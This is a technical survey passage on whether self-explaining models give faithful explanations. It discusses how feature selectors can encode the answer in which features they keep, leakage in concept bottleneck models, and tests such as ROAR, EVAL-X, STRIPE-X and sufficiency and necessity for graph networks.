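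The estimate pairs every set of weights with every set of features, as if the two varied independently. This is a rough approximation when thatched roofs are common in the countryside and rare in cities. The reward can also make the model less accurate. If most households in slums are poor, weights that reflect this make the answer easier to guess, so the reward discourages them, and the model loses that information unless the survey answers also supply it.

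### A bound on what the features contribute

Al-Shedivat and colleagues turn the entropy into a guarantee. Suppose the model is right with probability at least 1 − ε, the conditional entropy is at least δ bits, and there are |Y| possible answers. The features then add at least this much to the accuracy that the weights alone could reach:

(δ − 1) / log₂|Y| − ε

The bound follows from Fano's inequality. Let e be the error rate of someone who guesses the answer from θ. Then H(Y | θ) is at most h(e) + e × log₂(|Y| − 1), where h(e) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. Since h(e) can't exceed 1 bit, e must be at least (δ − 1)/log₂|Y|. The guesser is therefore right at most 1 − (δ − 1)/log₂|Y| of the time, and subtracting this from 1 − ε gives the bound.

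With ten classes, the highest possible entropy is 3.32 bits. If δ is 3 and ε is 0.05, the bound is 2/3.32 − 0.05, or about 0.55. Predictions from the weights alone could be right at most 40% of the time, and the model is right 95% of the time, so much of its accuracy must come from the features.

The bound is useless for tasks with two classes, such as the poverty task and the film reviews. The entropy cannot exceed 1 bit and log₂ 2 is 1, so the first term is at most zero and the bound is at most −ε.

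The weakness lies in replacing h(e) with 1. With two classes, the exact relation for a given θ is simply H = h(e), so an entropy corresponds to a definite accuracy for the best guess:

| Entropy given θ (bits) | Best accuracy from θ alone (%) |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50.0 |
| 0.90 | 68.4 |
| 0.77 | 77.5 |
| 0.72 | 80.1 |
| 0.50 | 89.0 |

At an entropy of 0.90, someone who never sees the features can still guess right two times out of three, even though 0.90 sounds close to the maximum.

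### The Ugandan entropies

The rows for 0.77 and 0.72 use the entropies that Al-Shedivat and colleagues report for M1 and M2, the two linear models their network used for household clusters in Uganda. They regard these entropies as high and say that the entropies and the network's accuracy together justify confidence in the explanations, but the table suggests otherwise. Someone who knew only which model the encoder had picked could be right on 77.5% of the M1 clusters and 80.1% of the M2 clusters. The full network reached 81.5%, so the survey answers would have added between 1.4 and 4.0 points. The standard error of the network's accuracy is about 1.5 points even if all 642 clusters served as test cases.

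This reading assumes that the entropies describe the true labels, which is doubtful. The choice between M1 and M2 comes from the images, and a logistic regression on the images was right only 62.5% of the time. The encoder may have extracted far more from the images than the regression did. Or the entropies may come from the training formula, which averages the network's own predicted probabilities. In that case they measure how well θ predicts the network's output, whether or not that output is correct.

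Neither reading shows that the network ignored the survey answers. A regression on those answers alone was right 75.7% of the time, so they contain information about poverty, and the images may provide much of the same information. But the entropies do not establish that the network used the answers, although its explanations imply that it did.

### One pixel is enough

A mask can encode the answer even more efficiently through its choice of which features to keep. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, to classify MNIST's handwritten digits from one pixel per image. It was right 96.0% of the time, against 97.8% for a network that used the whole image. A person couldn't recognise a digit from the brightness of one pixel, and a separately trained network given the same pixels was right only 11.4% of the time.

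A selector that receives the whole image can identify the digit, then keep pixel 1 if the digit is a 0, pixel 2 if it is a 1, and so on. The predictor learns which position stands for which digit and predicts the digit without using the pixel's value.

Jethani and colleagues prove that training favours such a code when the input fully determines the answer, there are at least as many features as classes, and every kept feature adds to the penalty. The selector can then use a different feature to indicate each class, so the predictor can be perfectly accurate with at most one feature kept per input. Keeping more features would increase the penalty without improving the predictions, so the best solution never keeps more than one, however many are needed to recognise the digit.

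A mask can also encode an uncertain answer. An image of 784 pixels allows 785 masks with at most one pixel, so with two classes the pixel's position could convey a probability in steps of about 0.13 percentage points. Allowing up to two pixels raises the number of masks to 307,721.

A real selector may not find the best code. On the digits, INVASE selected largely the same pixels for every image. A variant that Jethani and colleagues built for comparison signaled some 1s and 7s by keeping few or no pixels.

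### The feature that decides which others matter

Encoding is harder to notice in ordinary tables. Suppose poverty depends on the roof and chickens for rural households, and on crowding and rent for urban ones. For an urban household, a selector can check the location and then keep only crowding and rent. The predictor infers from this choice that the household is urban and applies the urban rule. The explanation lists two relevant features but leaves out the location, which determined how to use them.

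Jethani and colleagues use the term control-flow feature for a variable that determines which other features matter to a prediction. Their example is troponin, a blood test for heart damage. When a patient with chest pain has an abnormal result, heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death, but after a normal result a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation that lists only the scan leaves out the test that made the scan relevant. They prove that if each branch of the decision uses a different set of features, omitting the control-flow feature always scores better on the training objective, because the set already identifies the branch.

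They measured the omission on three artificial data sets in which the sign of feature 11 decides which other features determine the label. A correct explanation would therefore always include feature 11. L2X included it in 24%, 31% and 62% of cases, and INVASE in 41%, 47% and 38%. The theory predicts 0% for a perfectly trained model, so imperfect training improved these explanations. L2X also had to select a fixed number of features, and feature 11 can fill a spare place.

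The branches don't need different features. Ellinson and colleagues show that the absence of a feature can also serve as a code. The selector keeps the location for rural households and drops it for urban ones, and the predictor learns that a missing location means a city. Ellinson and colleagues prove that a selector can omit a feature this way at least as often as the feature's most common category occurs. For the sign of feature 11, that is half the time. In their tests, INVASE included feature 11 in about 51% of cases, and L2X did in about 58%. Feature 11 was almost the only relevant feature that INVASE missed. When they added it back to INVASE's explanations by hand, the share of relevant features found rose from 83–90% to more than 99.7% on all three data sets.

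### Training the predictor on random masks

A code in the selector's choice of features works only if the predictor has learned to decode it. Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X, which prevents the predictor from learning such a code by training it on random masks that keep each feature with probability one half. These masks contain no information about the input, so the predictor has to learn from the values of the kept features. The selector is then trained using this predictor, without changing it.

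REAL-X included feature 11 in every case on all three data sets. On the digits, it was right 93.8% of the time and kept pixels that a person would recognise as part of the digit. Two radiologists ranked the methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected areas gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 out of four, and the next best method had 2.29.

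The drawback is that the predictor has to work with any subset of the features. Eleven features have 2,048 subsets, which is manageable, but 784 pixels have more than 10²³⁵. Random masks also keep about half of the features, whereas the selector is meant to keep very few, so the predictor is rarely trained on the kind of input it will actually receive. Ellinson and colleagues found that the predictor's accuracy dropped quickly as they raised the penalty on kept features.

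### Can the selector still cheat?

Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage, but Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, conclude that it leaks. The two groups define leakage differently. Ellinson and colleagues ask whether the predictor can read a code in the mask, while Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand ask whether the choice of features reveals anything beyond the values of those features.

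A game with two fair coins shows the difference. The model must predict the number of heads, and each coin it is shown counts as a feature. A selector and predictor that train together can learn a code in which the selector shows the first coin if both are heads, the second coin if they differ, and nothing if both are tails. The predictor is then always right, and it receives an average of 0.75 coins.

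A predictor trained on random masks does not learn this code. When neither coin is shown, its best estimate is 1, the average number of heads. But the selector has access to both coins, so it can show neither when there is exactly one head and both otherwise. The squared error is again zero with one coin shown on average, although a method whose selection did not leak the answer would need both coins every time. The predictor's estimates are right for the evidence it receives, but the selector uses the answer to choose that evidence.

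Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector is free of leakage if and only if the probability of each mask depends only on the values that the mask keeps. Even the usual definition of a good explanation, the smallest set of features that preserves the predicted probability, violates this condition. Suppose 30% of all households are poor, and one household's complete answers also imply a 30% probability of being poor. The smallest set is then empty, but choosing it requires reading all the answers.

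To detect leakage, they computed a close approximation to the best accuracy that an honest selector could reach with a given number of features. Their test had ten yes-or-no features in five pairs, and the label was the square of the number of pairs in which both features were 1. If the first feature of a pair is 0, the second doesn't affect the label, so an honest selector that checks them in turn needs an average of 7.5 features to be certain of the label. TabNet, a network for tabular data with built-in feature selection, predicted the label perfectly from two features. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X also did better than an honest selector could.

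### Choosing features without seeing the rest

Oosterhuis and colleagues designed a method called sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR) that meets their condition. It begins with every feature hidden. At each step, the selector uses only the features already revealed to decide whether to stop and, if not, which feature to reveal next. It can never hide a revealed feature again. A value that stays hidden therefore never affects any decision, so the final mask cannot contain information about it. The sequence of steps also records how the prediction changed as features were revealed.

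The unavoidable drawback is that the first choice of feature cannot depend on the input, because no feature has been revealed yet. If the model may reveal only one feature, and every combination of values can occur, it has to use the same selection probabilities for every household. The probability of showing only the roof could depend only on the roof, and the probability of showing only the chickens could depend only on the chickens. The two must add up to one for every household, so neither can vary.

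SUWR did well despite this restriction. On three data sets with a deciding feature, it revealed that feature every time, and its AUC was 0.810, 0.816 and 0.896. A predictor given exactly the relevant features reached 0.818, 0.823 and 0.902, and the best of the leaking methods reached 0.792, 0.791 and 0.877. Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect that learning a code from the training data adds another way to overfit, which would explain why leaking did not improve predictions on new cases.

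Each step needs another pass through the selector, so the method is slow for inputs with many features. For small pictures of clothing, the researchers revealed patches of nine pixels at a time. The advantage over a fixed set of features depends on the data. On handwritten digits, it was very small once the model could see more than thirty pixels.

### Replacing values instead of hiding them

Hide&Seek, the method of Ellinson and colleagues, removes the visible gap that a code relies on. A network called Hide gives each feature a number m between 0 and 1. The second network, Seek, makes the prediction from blended values:

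blended value = m × (true value) + (1 − m) × (value drawn at random from the data)

If four people share each room and the random draw is 2, then m = 0.9 gives 3.8 and m = 0.1 gives 2.2. Both look like possible answers, so Seek gets no symbol for "dropped". The blend also varies smoothly with m, so ordinary gradients can train both networks together. The penalty on m starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, which lets the networks learn to predict before the penalty pushes them to use fewer features. When the penalty grew linearly instead, the average F1 score for choosing the right features fell from 97 to 83 out of 100.

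Three research groups tested selectors on the same artificial problem, in which feature 11 decides whether two or four other features matter:

| Method | Tested by | Relevant features found (%) | Irrelevant among those kept (%) | Feature 11 kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | Jethani and colleagues | 78.5 | 22.0 | 24.3 |
| INVASE | Jethani and colleagues | 80.6 | 1.3 | 41.1 |
| REAL-X | Jethani and colleagues | 98.4 | 10.7 | 100 |
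| REAL-X | Oosterhuis and colleagues | 99.9 | 41.9 | 100 |
| SUWR | Oosterhuis and colleagues | 98.0 | 20.0 | 100 |
| REAL-X | Ellinson and colleagues | 98 | 15 | 100 |
| Hide&Seek | Ellinson and colleagues | 99 | 4 | 100 |

The three REAL-X results in the fourth column differ so much that the settings must matter a great deal. Each group's new method also looks best in that group's own tests. Hide&Seek was clearly faster, taking 5 seconds to train and explain, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

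Its results were weaker on harder data. On data that paired artificial labels with real, strongly correlated features of credit card customers, 28% to 39% of the features it kept were irrelevant in the three tests with a deciding feature. When Ellinson and colleagues added 89 features of pure noise, its F1 scores on those three tests fell to between 66 and 77, and INVASE did better on one of them.

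The theoretical guarantee covers only an idealised version, in which m is always 0 or 1 and each random value is plausible given the kept features. Even then, the proof treats the set of kept features as fixed in advance, although Hide chooses it after seeing the input. Suppose half of all households answer yes to a question, and Hide keeps every yes and replaces every no with a random draw. Three quarters of the answers that reach Seek are then yes, instead of half, and any no that reaches Seek must be the household's real answer.

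Blending can also reveal the answers to yes-or-no questions that the method counts as dropped, meaning those with m below 0.5. With m = 0.3, a true yes blended with a random no gives 0.3, and a true no blended with a random yes gives 0.7. If the two answers agree, the value doesn't change, so Seek could recover every answer. This is much harder with continuous features, which the artificial tests used, and in those tests the values of m closely matched the true rules. Hide&Seek still leaks by the definition of Oosterhuis and colleagues, because Hide receives all the features before it selects any.

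### Concept scores that carry more than the concept

A concept bottleneck model usually passes on a score for each concept, such as 0.90, rather than a plain yes or no, so the score can carry information beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose two species of bird both have a yellow body, and the model scores that concept around 0.90 for one species and around 0.97 for the other. Both scores count as "yes", so the concept looks perfectly accurate, but the second part of the model can still use the difference to tell the species apart. A user who confirms the yellow body sets the score to the same value for both species. This erases the difference, which is one way a true correction can make an answer worse.

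Researchers distinguish two forms of leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines both using mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another. In task leakage, a concept's score gives more information about the answer than the concept's true value does. In inter-concept leakage, the score gives more information about a different concept than the true value does. In the clothing data, for example, if T-shirts, pullovers and shirts were equally common and scored 0.91, 0.94 and 0.97 on "tops", the scores would leak the log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, needed to tell the three apart.

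*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information. In principle, a single score could encode the entire image and still meet the objective.

One of their experiments used generated pictures of simple objects in a room. The task was to name the object's shape, but the concepts covered only other properties, such as its colour and size. A concept bottleneck model got every concept right and named the shape correctly 100% of the time. A stochastic concept model, which passes on only yes-or-no concepts, named the shape correctly 29.7% of the time. The concept bottleneck model's explanation would have listed accurate concepts that had almost nothing to do with its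 answer.

The scores also carried information that was useless for the task. Once the true concepts were known, the scores removed 21% of the remaining uncertainty about the picture's orientation. The energy-based model of Xu and colleagues removed 46%, slightly more than a network with no concepts.

### Forcing each score to mean one thing

Almudévar and colleagues propose a repair, the minimal concept bottleneck model, which penalises any variation in a score that its concept does not explain. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the score towards +3 when the true value is yes and towards −3 when it is no. The model also adds random noise to each score, which blurs small differences. If all yellow birds have nearly the same score for "yellow body", that score cannot also encode their species. Corrections become simpler too, because a user who changes a concept to yes can set its score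 to +3.

The table shows how often each model gave the right answer. The last four columns cover the shapes, small photographs, birds and animals. The columns for photographs, birds and animals use shortened concept lists.

| Model | Shapes (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | Birds (%) | Animals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 100.0 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 91.6 |
| Ordinary concept model | 100.0 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 91.1 |
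| Stochastic, yes-or-no concepts | 29.7 | 62.3 | 73.5 | 91.8 |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 100.0 | 72.4 | 78.3 | 90.6 |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 30.1 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 88.7 |

With the strong penalty, accuracy on shapes falls to about what yes-or-no concepts allow, so the leak has stopped. Almudévar and colleagues see this drop as a sign of success because the lost accuracy never came from the concepts. On the real photographs, accuracy with the strong penalty was 2 to 4 points lower than with the ordinary concept model.

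The weak penalty is less convincing. On the shapes, it cut the measured leakage about floor and wall colours from 18.1% to 2.5%, yet the model still identified every shape. Information about the shape must still have passed through the scores, and the measurement, which was based on floors and walls, did not detect it.

The evidence for the repair is stronger when users correct concepts. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts could increase the error of ordinary models, while minimal models with a weak or medium penalty gained the most from corrections. On the animal data, where all models leaked little, the methods performed almost identically.

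### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm but objects to treating all of it as a defect, because a model without leakage can match an ordinary network only if its list of concepts covers everything in the image that bears on the answer. Real lists seldom do, since labels are expensive, nobody can foresee every concept that a future task will need, and models with automatically generated concepts still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks. If a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model without leakage may be unable to recognise reptiles, however well it detects the concepts on the list.

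An experiment on the bird photographs supports this. As the list of concepts became shorter, all concept models lost accuracy, but those whose training limits task leakage lost more. The large gains from residual variables also support this, but not independently, because Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored that work too.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that calling leaky models uninterpretable is empty unless someone gives a testable definition of interpretability. Researchers commonly evaluate concept models by the accuracy of the answers, the accuracy of the concepts, and the improvement when a user corrects concepts. On this view, leakage is benign if the model keeps these properties, which it can do if training also minimises the error that remains when every concept has its true value. The results with residual variables are consistent with this, since simulating corrections during training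 restored the effect of real ones.

These measures are more useful to someone who wants to correct the model than to someone who wants to know why it gave an answer. The model that named shapes from irrelevant concepts predicted both the shapes and the concepts perfectly, so it would pass the first two measures. The third could reveal the problem, because setting every concept to its true value removes any other information the scores carried. But performance after corrections does not measure how much an uncorrected prediction depended on the concepts listed beside it.

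Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no concept model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. This conflates explaining the correct answer with explaining the model's prediction. A strict model with a short list cannot explain why an animal is a reptile, and it will often be wrong. Its prediction still follows entirely from the listed concepts, and a reader can check that. A leaking model is more accurate, but a reader cannot reconstruct its prediction from the named concepts.

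The two positions are closer on where the extra information should go. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding a separate variable for information the concepts miss, to keep it out of the scores. Espinosa Zarlenga counts such a bypass as leakage too, but a potentially useful kind. Like the side-channel in the clothing model, a separate variable can have its own row in the explanation, where a reader can see when it outweighs the named concepts. But ordinary training still allows the scores to carry the same information, so the model would also need a penalty like the one in the minimal design.

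## How is the faithfulness of these explanations tested?

Multiplying a household's survey answers by their weights and adding the results always gives the model's score, even when the weights already contain the prediction. Checking this sum therefore cannot detect encoding or leakage. A stronger test makes a change, for example to a feature or the network that uses it, and compares the result with what the explanation implies.

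### Deleting one feature at a time

The simplest test is to delete a feature, run the model again and record how much the probability of the predicted class falls. If the explanation is faithful, deleting the features it ranks highest should cause the largest drops. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure this agreement by correlating the features' relevance scores with the drops in probability.

Even when a model is fully transparent, its explanations can correlate imperfectly with how its predictions change when features are deleted. For the first household in the poverty example, which has a score of 0.4, deleting the thatched roof lowers the probability of poverty by 0.29, deleting the crowding lowers it by 0.43, and deleting the chickens raises it by 0.17. These changes have a correlation of 0.999 with the contributions but only 0.84 with the weights, so a published correlation means little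 unless the researchers state whether they used contributions or weights.

Deletion is also hard to define for most networks. An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so researchers usually make the deleted pixels black or give them an average value. The classifier was never trained on photographs with blacked-out patches, and Jethani and colleagues point out that its behavior on such inputs is unpredictable. The predicted probability may drop because the deleted patch mattered or because the picture is so unusual. Survey data have a similar problem if zero means "no", because setting "thatched roof" to zero gives the household a different roof instead of removing the information about its roof.

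Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola can remove a feature from a self-explaining network by setting its weight to zero and leaving the input alone, which avoids strange inputs. However, this tests only the final sum, not the network that produced the weights. Suppose a model computes x² and, at x = 3, explains the result as a weight of 3 times x. It passes because removing the weight lowers the prediction by 9, as the explanation implies. Yet near x = 3, the prediction changes six times as fast as x, not three times, as the weight implies. A model that computes x₁ + 3x₂ also passes if it assigns weights of 7 and 0 when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4. Changing x₂ from 4 to 3 and letting the network produce new weights would reveal the error, because the prediction would fall from 14 to 11 even though x₂ had a weight of 0.

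When the weights come from a separate context, changing a survey answer doesn't change them, so both versions of the test give the same result, and neither detects encoding. For example, an encoder might give crowding a weight of +2 for every poor household and −2 for every other household. For a poor household with two people per sleeping room, deleting the crowding value lowers the predicted probability of poverty from 0.98 to 0.50, which seems to confirm that crowding decided the prediction.

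### Retraining after deletion

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to address the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The researcher deletes the top-ranked features from every training and test case, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model has trained on inputs with gaps, a loss of accuracy should mean that the deleted features held information the remaining ones lacked. In a variant, the new model trains on only the top-ranked features, and high accuracy is evidence for the explanation.

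A test that deletes features and retrains the model evaluates a different model from the one that gave the explanation. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), which builds on ROAR, justifies this by noting that similar architectures tend to learn similar classifiers. But the new model may use a substitute for what the researcher deleted. If two survey answers always agree, deleting one doesn't reduce the new model's accuracy, even if the original model relied on it entirely.

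The variant has a more serious weakness, because retraining on the selected features lets the new model learn whatever answer the selector has encoded in its choice of features, as Jethani and colleagues warn. With L2X's single pixels, the new model could learn which position stands for which digit, as L2X's own predictor did. *Don't be fooled* (2023) makes the same criticism and adds that retraining for every type of explanation takes a lot of computing.

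### A predictor trained on random subsets

Jethani and colleagues propose a test, EVAL-X, that prevents the evaluating network from learning the code. This network trains on random masks, like the predictor in REAL-X, and then predicts the answer from the features in each explanation. The table shows the results on handwritten digits.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor (%) | EVAL-X accuracy (%) |
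|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's score of 11.4% is about what one would get by answering "1" for every image. The gap for INVASE is also large. REAL-X has an advantage by design, since its selector trains with a predictor of the same kind as the evaluator. The evaluator, like REAL-X's predictor, gets little training on very small explanations. Jethani and colleagues checked the evaluator against separate models trained for each subset of features and found similar results, but nobody can train a separate model for every subset of 784 pixels.

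EVAL-X is much less sensitive to a missing control-flow feature, which determines which other features matter. On the first artificial data set with such a feature, L2X and INVASE both left it out more than half the time. Even so, L2X's accuracy rose slightly, from its own 67.1% to 68.4% under EVAL-X, and INVASE's fell only from 71.3% to 66.8%. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) treats a 10% drop as the sign of encoding, so both methods would pass.

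A selector can also choose irrelevant features that lead the evaluator to the right answer. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give the example of a film review that calls the film "not great" and the writer's day "terrible". A selector with access to the whole review can detect that the film was bad and then select "terrible", because that word alone is a stronger sign of a bad review. The evaluator then predicts the right answer from a word that doesn't describe the film.

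The test also depends on which labels the evaluator learns to predict. Training it on true labels measures whether the selected features are informative about the world. Puli and colleagues note that, to test an explanation of a particular model, the labels should come from that model. Otherwise, an explanation that correctly shows the model's reliance on a feature uninformative about the true labels gets a poor score.

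### The radiologists' ranking

Jethani and colleagues ran a second kind of test on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. Each method selected patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Under EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, little better than guessing. Two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 of these X-rays by whether they were enough for a diagnosis. They saw the selections in random order and could give ties.

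| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| REAL-X | 1.08 |
| BASE-X (selector and predictor trained together) | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 2.85 |
| L2X | 3.57 |

The ranking measures plausibility. The radiologists could tell whether the edges of the heart and chest were visible, which is what a doctor needs to see, but they couldn't tell what the network had used. A program that outlined the heart in every image without consulting the network would probably have ranked near the top. If a network diagnosed patients from a label in the corner of the image, an explanation that faithfully showed the label would rank last. The ranking is good evidence that doctors would find REAL-X's selections useful, but EVAL-X provides better evidence about encoding.

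### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues define encoding in terms of what the choice of features adds to their values. Let v be the set of selected features, a their values, and E a variable that is 1 if the selector chose exactly that set. The explanation encodes if, with some positive probability, E still carries information about the answer y once the values are known:

p(y | x_v = a, E = 1) ≠ p(y | x_v = a)

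An invented population, based on one of their examples, illustrates the definition. Half of the households are rural, half have a thatched roof and half are crowded, and these three traits are independent. Among rural households, 90% of those with a thatched roof are poor, compared with 10% of those without. Among urban households, 90% of the crowded ones are poor, compared with 10% of the rest, and the roof makes no difference. A selector shows only the roof for rural households and only the crowding for urban ones.

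Among all households with a thatched roof, 70% are poor. Among those for which the selector chose to show the thatched roof, 90% are poor, because they are all rural. The difference comes from the choice of feature, so the explanation encodes. If the selector showed the roof for every household, the explanation would not encode, because the choice would carry no information.

The definition makes it possible to ask which scores catch encoding. Puli and colleagues say a score detects encoding weakly if the explanation with the best possible score never encodes. Strong detection also requires every explanation that encodes to score below every one that does not. They propose a score called STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

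STRIPE-X = E[log p(y | x_v = a)] − α × E[I(E; y | x_v = a)]

The first term is EVAL-X, measured by log-likelihood instead of accuracy. I is the mutual information between the choice and the answer, and it is zero if the explanation does not encode. The table gives the exact scores for the invented population, with α = 20, the value that Puli and colleagues use. For ROAR, it gives the best accuracy from the remaining answers, and lower is better.

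| What the explanation shows | ROAR (%) | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location and the answer that matters there | 50 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the answer that matters there (encodes) | 50 | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always the roof | 70 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always the location | 70 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

ROAR gives the encoding explanation the best possible result. Once the decisive answer is removed, the location alone is useless, so the remaining answers predict no better than chance. ROAR therefore fails even at weak detection. EVAL-X detects encoding weakly because it gives the complete explanation the highest score, but it still ranks the encoding explanation above the two that never vary. STRIPE-X ranks it at the bottom. Puli and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, STRIPE-X does this to every explanation that encodes.

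A score below the negative entropy of the answer, −0.69 here, is a sign of encoding, because an explanation that doesn't encode can't score lower than this if the probabilities are exact. Puli and colleagues used this threshold on composite pictures in which a colour determines which of two animal photographs supplies the label. REAL-X was designed to prevent encoding, but when they limited it to one of the four patches, it always selected the relevant animal instead of the colour. It therefore encodes when it has no room for the control-flow feature, which in these pictures is the colour.

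In practice, networks have to estimate the probabilities. In the picture experiment, the explanation that omitted the colour scored −0.41 under EVAL-X and −0.87 under STRIPE-X, which implies an estimated mutual information of only 0.023. If the estimate had been below 0.014, the explanation would have passed. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that estimation errors can produce wrong results.

Strong detection also reflects a judgement about what matters. It ranks "always the location", which predicts nothing in this population, above an explanation that shows the decisive answer for every household. This ranking suits someone checking whether an explanation hides its reasons, but makes less sense for someone who already knows the household's location.

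### Sufficiency and necessity

All of these scores depend on a second network. A more direct approach is to change the input and rerun the original model. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, apply it to graph neural networks, whose input consists of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In the self-explaining kind, a selector keeps part of the graph, R, and a predictor classifies the graph from that part alone. Two formulas measure how far the prediction depends on R:

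sufficiency: Suf(R) = exp(−E[Δ]), with random changes outside R

necessity: Nec(R) = 1 − exp(−E[Δ]), with random changes inside R

Δ is 1 if the predicted class changes and 0 otherwise. Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of sufficiency (Suf) and necessity (Nec), 2 × Suf × Nec / (Suf + Nec). If changes outside the explanation alter the prediction 10% of the time and changes inside it do so 60% of the time, sufficiency is 0.90, necessity is 0.45 and faithfulness is 0.60. Under Azzolin and colleagues' formula, necessity cannot exceed 1 − 1/e, or 0.63, although they give its maximum as 1. Faithfulness therefore cannot exceed 0.77.

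The smallest explanation of a prediction can have a faithfulness of zero. For example, a model that detects whether a graph contains any edge will answer "yes" for a triangle. One edge is enough to produce that answer, so the smallest explanation is a single edge, and its sufficiency is perfect. But deleting that edge leaves two others and the answer is still "yes", so the explanation's necessity is zero, which makes its faithfulness zero too. An explanation has some necessity only if it contains every edge in the graph, whether there are three or a hundred.

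Common training objectives reward exactly these smallest explanations, as Azzolin and colleagues prove for networks with perfect accuracy and all-or-nothing masks. Such explanations can also fail to distinguish one rule from another. Suppose a second model outputs "yes" if every node has an edge and "no" otherwise. For any graph where both models output "yes", a single edge is a smallest explanation for both, so a reader could not tell from it which model made the prediction. If the second model outputs "no" because one of three nodes is isolated, any one of the three nodes alone is a valid smallest explanation, including either of the two that are connected.

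An explanation can still be correct when its necessity is zero. In the triangle, the predictor received one edge and based its answer on it. If somebody deletes that edge, the selector can choose another. The explanation correctly identifies what the predictor used, but not what would have to change for the answer to be different. A single faithfulness figure combines these two questions, so reporting sufficiency and necessity separately is more informative.

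Both figures also depend on the choice of random changes. Deleting edges can produce molecules that could not exist, so the model is again tested on unfamiliar inputs. The digit explanations of Bassan and colleagues show how much the choice can matter, since they usually held up under small changes but not on a black background.

### Running the model on its own explanation

If an explanation contains everything that determined the prediction, a model that receives only the explanation should select the same parts again. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes graph networks that fail this test. The network gives every edge a score between 0 and 1, then scores the edges again using the graph weighted by the first scores. The inconsistency is measured as the average absolute difference between the two sets of scores.

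All the representative designs in earlier work were inconsistent, though mostly on edges that people had marked as unimportant. Tai and colleagues trace the inconsistency to the way graph networks compute scores. Each node's representation includes information from its neighbours, so when the first pass weakens some edges, the scores of nearby edges can change. They suggest that the network has learned to rate some edges high or low regardless of their surroundings, while the scores of the remaining edges depend on their surroundings.

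An experiment with the penalty on explanation size supports this view. Under weak penalties, the scores of important edges depended little on their surroundings, and accuracy was about 95% to 97%. Under the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to 81%, and even the scores of important edges became sensitive to their surroundings. A very short explanation may therefore be unreliable because the network can no longer include everything it needs.

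Tai and colleagues use the inconsistency to correct the scores. With m for an edge's first score and Δs for the change in the second pass, the new score is

max(0, (1 − η × Δs) × m)

Suppose an unimportant edge scores 0.8 and then 0.3, while an important one scores 0.7 both times. With η = 1, the first edge falls to 0.4 and the second stays at 0.7, so the important edge now ranks higher. Any η above 0.25 gives the same order. The extra pass adds about 4% to 6% more computation, and the method improved the explanations across the designs and data sets tested.

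The corrected scores did not produce the original prediction, so the model has to predict again from them for the explanation to count as built in. Consistency alone is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a selector that always chose the same edge would be perfectly consistent regardless of what the predictor did with that edge.

### Measuring leakage

Concept models need a different test, which checks for leakage: whether a score such as 0.93 for "yellow body" carries information beyond the concept. The simplest measure, which Kalampalikis and colleagues use, is how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts alone. By this measure, the ordinary concept model leaks 31.2 points on their incomplete clothing data. But the measure misses a lot of leakage. On the bird data, for example, perfect concepts allow 100% accuracy, so the measured leakage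 is zero however much the scores leak.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure the extra information directly. With c for the true concepts and ĉ for the model's scores, leakage is

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. If the true concepts leave three equally likely garments, H is 1.58 bits. If adding the scores reduces H to 0.58 bits, the scores leak 1 bit. One classifier estimates H from the true concepts alone, and a second estimates it from the true concepts and the scores together.

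Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of leakage. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell, but their reliability depended on the type of classifier, the noise and the number of features. Some estimates were negative, although the true value cannot be. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, gave the steadiest results. A leakage estimate from one classifier on a small data set is therefore more useful for comparing models than for measuring the absolute amount of leakage.

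*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) measures task leakage and inter-concept leakage separately, by comparing how much information a concept's score and the true concept each carry about the answer or about other concepts. In a demonstration, the answer was "yes" if either of two concepts was present. When training put little weight on getting the concepts right, the scores for the first concept resembled the answer more than they resembled the concept itself.

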